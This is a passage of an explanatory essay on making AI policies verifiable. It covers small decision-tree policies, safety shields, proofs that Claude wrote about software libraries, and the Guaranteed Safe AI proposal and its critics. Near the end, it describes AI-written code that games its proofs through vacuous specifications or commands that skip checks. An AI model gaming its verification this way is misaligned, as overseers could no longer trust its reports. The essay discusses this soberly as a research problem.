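With 100 obstacles there are at most 201 lines in each direction. The tree needs eight questions per direction to find the rectangle and three more to choose the corner, for a total of 19. But it may have to distinguish about 40,000 rectangles, so a person could follow any one decision but couldn't read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call such trees interpretable without checking whether they are. The number of dimensions matters even more, because a box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners to compare.

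The result still holds if every move has the same probability of failing and leaving the robot in place. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether it holds under other kinds of noise. A robot with momentum, or one among moving people, doesn't fit the assumptions. The theorem also doesn't show how to learn a policy for an unknown maze, since the construction starts from a complete list of obstacles. Mansour and colleagues note that nobody has found an interpretable policy for chess, Go or Atari video games that is as good as the known networks, though one might exist.

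### About 40,000 small policies

The broadest experiment on small policies is the one by Kohler and colleagues, whose method of rewriting policies as plain code came up earlier. In March 2025 they reported copying trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four classes:

- linear policies
- ordinary decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees of the same sizes, whose questions can combine several inputs
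- small neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 neurons

The tasks were eight classic control exercises, four simulated robots and four Atari games. On the classic exercises, the small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated. The average small policy did not match its network on the robots and games, although some passed Kohler and colleagues' threshold for counting a task as solved.

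Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables in the version tested, and the half-cheetah task, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state variables. No class of policy was best on every task: a small neural network offered the best compromise between simplicity and reward for landing a spacecraft, while a decision tree did for Pong.

Kohler and colleagues then trained a random forest to use a task's features to predict how simple its good policies would be. The number of state variables was the most important feature, accounting for 81% of the total importance in predicting how long a policy takes to compute an action and 36% in predicting the size of its code.

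Part of this link arises simply because a linear policy or a network needs more weights when it has more inputs, even if the task is no harder. There were also only 16 tasks, and those with the most inputs were all video games. Seaquest differs from Pong in other ways, such as having 18 possible actions instead of six.

The failure on Seaquest is only weak evidence that the game needs a large policy. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies played Atari games, which is roughly 100 per game, while each classic exercise had more than 4,000. The small neural networks also failed, so the problem was not specific to readable policies. Policies of these sizes may be too small for Seaquest, or imitation may have worked badly with so few attempts.

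The success on Pong is also limited, because the policies received a list of named objects and their positions instead of pixels. Another program had already identified and located the objects.

Small networks are easier to verify than large ones. When Kohler and colleagues checked random specifications, the time needed for a proof grew roughly exponentially with the size of the network.

### How much reward the trees lose

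A policy can count as having "solved" a task while scoring far below the best network. Kohler and colleagues set the threshold for the half-cheetah at 3,000 points, about a third of what strong networks score. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compared trees of up to 1,024 leaves directly with the networks they imitated. Reward scales differ between tasks, but higher is always better.

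| Task | State variables | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on the tasks with up to eight state variables, and better on the lunar lander, where the network did unusually poorly. On the two robots with 17 variables, they lost 44% and 54% of the reward. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves is probably responsible. Another likely reason is that these robots need finely graded forces, while each leaf of an ordinary tree gives one fixed action.

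The half-cheetah also shows how much the measured loss depends on which network the simpler policy is compared with. In 2018 Bastani and colleagues trained a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, 4% below their network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored higher, at about 5,000, but trailed its teacher network by far more because that network was twice as good. The linear policy of Mania and colleagues also reached about 5,000. These figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different versions of the simulator, but networks have clearly reached rewards that none of these simpler policies approached.

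Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees, removing branches that the policy rarely used and undoing any cut that reduced the reward too much. A tree for a version of the lunar lander with continuous engine thrust shrank from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 237 to 206, still above the 200 needed for the task to count as solved. These averages are uncertain because the results varied so much between runs. At an intermediate stage of pruning, a tree with 116 leaves scored only 138.

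### Training trees without a teacher

Training a small decision tree to imitate a neural network can produce a worse policy than the tree could otherwise have learned. Suppose the network takes the fastest route through a building, which has 30 turns, while following the outer wall takes slightly longer. A tree with only a few rules might learn some of the turns and get lost, when it could have learned to follow the wall. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic limit of imitation and searches for the best tree directly.

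The method applies to tasks whose states and transition probabilities can all be listed. It starts with some policy and calculates the future reward from every state. It then searches for the tree of a given depth whose actions look best according to those values, recalculates the values for the new tree, and repeats. Like TreeFARMS, the search discards whole groups of trees that can't be good enough. The procedure is guaranteed to reach the best possible policy only if a tree of the chosen depth can express it.

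Xiong and colleagues tested decision trees of depth three on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states. In one task, a tiger chases a randomly moving antelope on a grid of 25 squares. A tree with eight leaves gave a policy for all 625 states, with rules such as moving up when the tiger is low on the grid. It scored 0.84 on the paper's normalised scale, and a tree of depth four scored 0.92.

Their results also show that a search can easily miss a good small tree. On a task based on the FireWire communication standard, the method introduced in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) scored 0.05 after an hour with depth three. SPOT scored about −0.01 when it started from scratch and 0.64 when it started from a tree that the older method had found in five minutes. A low score for a small tree may therefore mean only that the search missed a better tree of the same size.

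Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, train decision trees by trial and error with the standard methods for networks, which adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the reward. These methods normally can't find that direction for a tree, because its action stays the same until an input crosses a threshold and then changes suddenly. Their method, SYMPOL, uses the real tree to choose actions but treats its yes-or-no questions as smooth curves when calculating the adjustments. The finished tree is the policy that was trained, so no copying step is needed.

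| Task | SYMPOL tree | Tree copied from a network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

The SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with about 290 for the copied trees. SYMPOL also matched or beat networks on some small grid puzzles, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava" that suit a tree's tests. On the lunar lander it did far worse than the network. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree had only slightly more nodes and scored 206 on a closely related version of that task, so SYMPOL probably did badly because of its search, not because of a limit on what small trees can express.

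Reading a tree can also reveal faults that don't show in its reward. In one puzzle, the policy had to get past lava to a goal that was always in the same corner. SYMPOL's tree solved it every time, but its rules showed that it followed the wall and had no rule for recognising the goal. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the policy got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree solved the changed puzzles.

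### The Rashomon effect for policies

In December 2025, Gross and colleagues defined a Rashomon set for control policies. Policies belong to the same set only if they learned from the same data, behave identically in the environment and differ internally, for example in which inputs influence them most. This is stricter than a direct application of the Rashomon effect, which would include all policies whose expected reward is within a tolerance of the best.

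Gross and colleagues used a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A program called Storm calculated the best policy from a complete model of the task, and the researchers trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each from a different random starting point. Passengers appear at random places, so the researchers compared the networks by probabilistic model checking instead of test runs. Starting from the first state, a program looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The result is a complete record of the states the policy can reach and how likely each step is.

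Of the 100 networks, 82 had identical maps and always completed the five jobs. Gross and colleagues chose five of the 82 that ranked the inputs differently by importance, and increased the number of jobs. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, two succeeded 94% and 18% of the time, and two always failed. With nine jobs, all five always failed. Even when networks behave perfectly and identically under one specification, it is therefore hard to predict how they will behave under another.

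The five networks were more useful together. The researchers built a policy that allows any action chosen by at least one of them, and used Storm to show that some way of choosing among the allowed actions completes ten jobs with certainty. This check involved 6,209 states instead of the 72,064 in the full model.

None of this establishes that a simple policy exists. The 82 networks all choose the same actions in the states they visit. Whether a short tree could also choose those actions depends on what the actions are, so finding more networks that agree on them provides no further evidence. The definition also excludes policies that behave differently but do almost as well, such as a simpler rule that sends a taxi on a slightly longer route. Simple policies are most likely to be among these. SPOT's search is more relevant evidence, because it compares small trees by reward and doesn't require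 them to copy another policy.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known verified policy with a practical origin is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks rather than a tree or a linear policy. Its 45 networks are the ones mentioned earlier as a test for verification programs. The system's designers modelled encounters between two aircraft, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers later trained the networks to approximate the table in about three megabytes, so that the system would fit on aircraft hardware. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would be at the same height.

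The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five options: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. Katz and colleagues used the networks as the main test of Reluplex in 2017. One of their specifications requires that a network never advise doing nothing when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The networks are too large to read but small enough for such checks, which are easier with so few inputs.

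Each of these specifications covers a single piece of advice, as the braking tree's did. A proof that two aircraft never collide would have to cover the sequence of advice over time. It would also need a model of how quickly the aircraft turns, how accurate its sensors are and what the other aircraft might do.

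## Verifying a smaller part, or a program that a complex model writes

A regulation can require proofs without making developers give up large networks. A developer can put a small verified program between the network and the world, or have the network write ordinary software and then prove properties of that software. Both methods already give guarantees, but only for tasks where somebody can state precisely what must not happen.

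### One step of a shielded driving policy

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that checks the actions open to a policy and blocks the unsafe ones. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines it as a function $S(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. If the policy $\pi$ chooses actions with certain probabilities, the shielded policy is

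$$\pi_S(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a')}$$

The shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If no action is safe, the system takes a default action.

Suppose a large network drives a vehicle at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 29 metres away, and chooses a new action every half second. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 m/s each second, so the vehicle needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$. The shield permits an action only if the vehicle could still stop afterwards before reaching the obstacle.

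| Action | Network's probability | Distance left after the step | Distance then needed to stop | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (by 2 m/s each second) | 70% | 21.8 m | 22.5 m | 0% |
| Hold speed | 20% | 22.0 m | 19.6 m | 67% |
| Brake | 10% | 22.6 m | 13.2 m | 33% |

After any permitted action, the vehicle can still stop in time by braking, so braking is permitted at the next step and at every step after that. A vehicle that starts far enough away therefore never hits the obstacle, whatever the network proposes. The proof uses only the shield's rule and the braking formula, so it holds even if the network has a billion weights.

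The guarantee depends on the formula being right. On a wet road, braking might reduce the speed by only 4 m/s each second. The vehicle would then need 24.5 metres to stop from 14 m/s, but it would have only 22 metres if it had held its speed. The designer can build the shield for wet roads, but on dry roads the vehicle must then keep 25% more stopping distance than it needs. The proof also assumes that the obstacle stays still and that the sensors measure its distance correctly. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* points out that an inaccurate shield may also discard the best action even though it is safe.

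Most environments have no formula as convenient as the one for braking. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a model of the environment and calculates the risk of every action in every state. This is practical for small grids, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The user also chooses a risk threshold for single actions, but as with the robot on the ledge, this doesn't cap the total risk.

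### What shields do to reward

A shield only removes actions, so it cannot raise the highest reward a policy could reach. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1 point, falling into lava loses 1 and each step loses 0.01. A ten-step path beside the lava, with a 2% chance of slipping in at the last step, averages 0.86 points. A safe detour of 20 steps earns 0.80. A shield that blocks any action with a risk above 1% forces the policy to take the detour, which lowers the average reward by 0.06 points. If falling in lost 5 points, the short path would average only 0.78, and the shield would not reduce the reward because the best policy would take the detour anyway.

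In experiments, shielded policies have usually earned more reward than unshielded ones, because the shield makes learning easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a test on a grid with slippery floors and lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded policies earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded policy reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In a second task, where an adversary chased the policy, the shielded policy could concentrate on the task, while the unshielded one never learned to escape and its reward stayed low.

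*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found similar benefits in tasks where the policy sees only part of the state. The shielded policies were the only ones that never violated the specification, and they learned faster.

These experiments compare policies with similar amounts of training, so they mostly measure how the shield affects the search. They don't show how much reward a policy that already plays almost perfectly would lose with a shield, which is what a developer with a strong network would care about. On the half-cheetah, small trees and linear policies reached about half the best networks' reward. A shielded network might lose far less, but only if somebody could specify which movements are unsafe.

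Training with a shield can also make a policy depend on it. In the game Snake, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that every version of shielded training earned more reward than unshielded training. But when the researchers removed the shield afterwards, the policies trained without one did clearly better and had fewer safety violations. In the tasks with hidden states, policies trained with a shield still did better after it was removed, and did best when it was phased out gradually. Rewards in those tasks were rare, so the early successes may have mattered more than practice at avoiding danger. The proof holds only while the shield is on, so a regulation that relied on shields would have to require them in operation as well as in training.

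### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

In the other method, the complex model writes a program and a proof, a small checker confirms the proof, and the finished product runs only the program. Kleppmann would prefer such code to handwritten code, "with all its artisanal bugs".

The largest published example concerns software that people had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software for crashes by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs, and Claude turned these tests into theorems.

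EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports theorems that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in 239 test programs built from the libraries. Rocq, an established proof checker, accepted every proof. The work took a few weeks, whereas verifying the kernel of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, and Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but people do need to read the theorems and the model of the computer.

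The theorems cover only the chosen entry points, so a library may have bugs elsewhere. They also don't require correct output. Claude patched some of the libraries before proving theorems about them, so those proofs don't cover the versions people had installed. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude failed to prove, so 123 is a count of successes, not a success rate.

A proof also depends on its model of the computer. Claude's proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors with a simple version of the standard C library, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with the more complicated glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that a routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the simple version and 316 in the one that glibc selected for the researchers' processor.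 Six weeks after starting, the companies Zellic and V12 published what they believe is the first proof covering a complete run of an x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference, and it doesn't rule out a crash before the main part of the program begins.

Other projects have proved both that a program doesn't crash and that it does its job. *Who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems concerns compressing data and then decompressing it. This theorem is a far stronger specification than "doesn't crash", but it fits in a few lines.

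### Success rates, and correct programs that are too slow

Benchmarks give a rougher picture because models have improved so quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Counting a task as solved if any model solved it, the models solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The figure was 44.2% in Verus, where proofs must deal with machine-level details such as numbers that grow too large to store, and 26.8% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model, GPT-5, solved 30.9% of the Verus tasks and 17.9% of the Lean tasks. These results date from September 2025, more than a year before Claude's proofs about the libraries, so they are best read as a starting point.

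*AxDafny* (2026) reports newer results for a system that lets Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, revise its work after each error message. The system verified 725 of 782 programs (92.7%) on DafnyBench, where the main job is to supply missing proof hints. It also wrote verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competitive programming problems. When the researchers translated these 52 programs into Python and ran them on the original tests, only six passed. Forty-four were too slow, and two used too much memory.

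Requiring proof can also make programs slower. The programs gave the right answers, but the system had found simple methods that were easy to prove correct and took too long on large inputs. Part of the delay may come from translating the programs into Python, which is a slow language. A specification can limit the number of steps, but this makes the proof harder.

A model can also produce a valid proof of something worthless. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output is in ascending order". The specification for a sorting program must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) deals with such failures in AI-written code. It mentions mechanical checks for missing requirements, requirements that are true of any program, and commands that make the checker skip a proof. A second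 language model looks for other ways of cheating, but its judgement is unverified.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the networks

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using the method for AI itself. In their plan, neural networks discover knowledge and algorithms, AI turns these into ordinary software with a proof attached, and the software replaces the networks. Special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof but not the program that checks the proof. That checker can be tiny, and an existing one for all of standard mathematics has 300 lines.

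They argue that this replacement should involve no "performance hit". They think networks are powerful because training can improve them in small steps, which is hard to do with ordinary code. Once training has found a good algorithm, a conventional program can run it just as fast. They suggest several exercises, including training a network to sort lists and then recovering the sorting method from its weights.

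The argument is sound if a network has learned something like a sorting method. A network is already a program, so a program with equal performance always exists, but the plan needs one with enough structure for a proof. Nobody has shown that every useful network contains such a program. A language model may have learned a vast number of small regularities in word use that no short algorithm summarises. The weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits people can partly trace, needed 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary ones. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe language models as too messy to verify easily, and propose that AI should extract the programs.

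They also argue that provable safety is the only real safety. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is true of proofs that exist in principle, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find or store. A system without a known proof may therefore have no flaw, although nobody can rule one out.

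Tegmark and Omohundro don't rest everything on zero cost. They consider human survival worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly very large sums.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader framework that doesn't require replacing the network. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

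"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for each part of its framework. World models range from none at all, through black-box simulators and causal models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs that a person can read. In the paper's self-driving car example, which resembles a large shield, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system with fewer safety rules takes over when they don't.

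Most of the progress since 2024 described here concerns the verifier. Besides Claude's proofs, there are efforts to verify whole applications, such as the Signal Shot project, which Gavran mentions in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models as proofs have become easier to produce. They describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude rewrite a software package in mathematical form, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. That is useful, but in their view it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the mathematical version.

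### Can anyone write the world model?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the specific things that could go wrong and ask whether they would.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesis machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. The proof is feasible if the pathogens are defined by a fixed list of sequences, because a program can compare each order with the list. But the list wouldn't include a new virus. Proving that no order could ever harm anyone would require a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body, which nobody has.

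Dalrymple and colleagues answer the charge that the world is too complex in several ways. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This is correct, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. To get a 99% guarantee over the same number of steps, somebody has to justify an error rate of about one in 100,000.

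Another reply is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models of the world must be possible. But a safety guarantee has to cover every path that could lead to harm, while a plan needs only one path to succeed. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can turn into an auditable model.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate enough for a proof. A developer who relies on testing also usually promises less than one who offers a proof.

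People are too complex to model exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing a range of possible human behaviour and proving that the system is safe for all of it. This limits performance. A car that had to be safe whatever a pedestrian could physically do could barely move along a busy street. Narrowing the range lets the car drive normally, but the guarantee then fails when somebody does something outside that range. Dalrymple and colleagues think their systems could plausibly stay competitive with systems that have no guarantees, but they offer no measurements.

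A co-author of the proposal defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the discussion of that post, one critic asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The critic also asked what share of economically valuable work such systems could do if they were confined to tasks with provable solutions. One comment called verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible". Another commenter agreed that most of the plan was immature but thought the part about securing software could work. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries support that commenter's view of software, but they don't address the question about psychology.

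### Which tasks reduce to a program

This approach suits tasks whose specifications refer only to things inside a computer, such as files, passwords and lists. Specifications about the physical world require a model of it, and some tasks have no adequate specification.

| Task | A specification somebody can write | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The output is in order and has the same items as the input | Speed |
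| Compression | Decompressing gives back the original file | Whether the file gets smaller |
| Access control | Nobody gets in without valid credentials | Stolen passwords |
| Translating a program into another language | Both versions give the same results | Faults in the original |
| Driving | No collisions, according to a model of the road | Whatever the model omits |
| Open conversation | None so far for "never gives harmful advice" | – |

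For some tasks, finding a good answer is hard but checking one is easy. For example, an airline's crew schedule must keep everyone within the legal working hours. A neural network can propose schedules by any method, and a short verified program can reject those that break the rules. The airline loses almost nothing if most proposals pass, but the checker guarantees only that a schedule is legal, so it can still be a poor one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a general version of this approach, in which an opaque AI must supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends.

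Verifying a chatbot's conversation fails at the step of writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the listener and on what happens afterwards. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful avoids that problem, but requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but differ from it once a capable system optimises against the list.

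Developers can still prove things about the software around a chatbot. Suppose a shop's chatbot issues refunds by sending requests to a separate program. A proof about that program can guarantee that no refund exceeds $100 without a manager's approval, however a customer manipulates the conversation. The shop can still use the best language model it can buy, and the only drawback is that legitimate refunds over $100 have to wait for a manager. The proof doesn't cover what the chatbot says, so the chatbot could still tell a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas.
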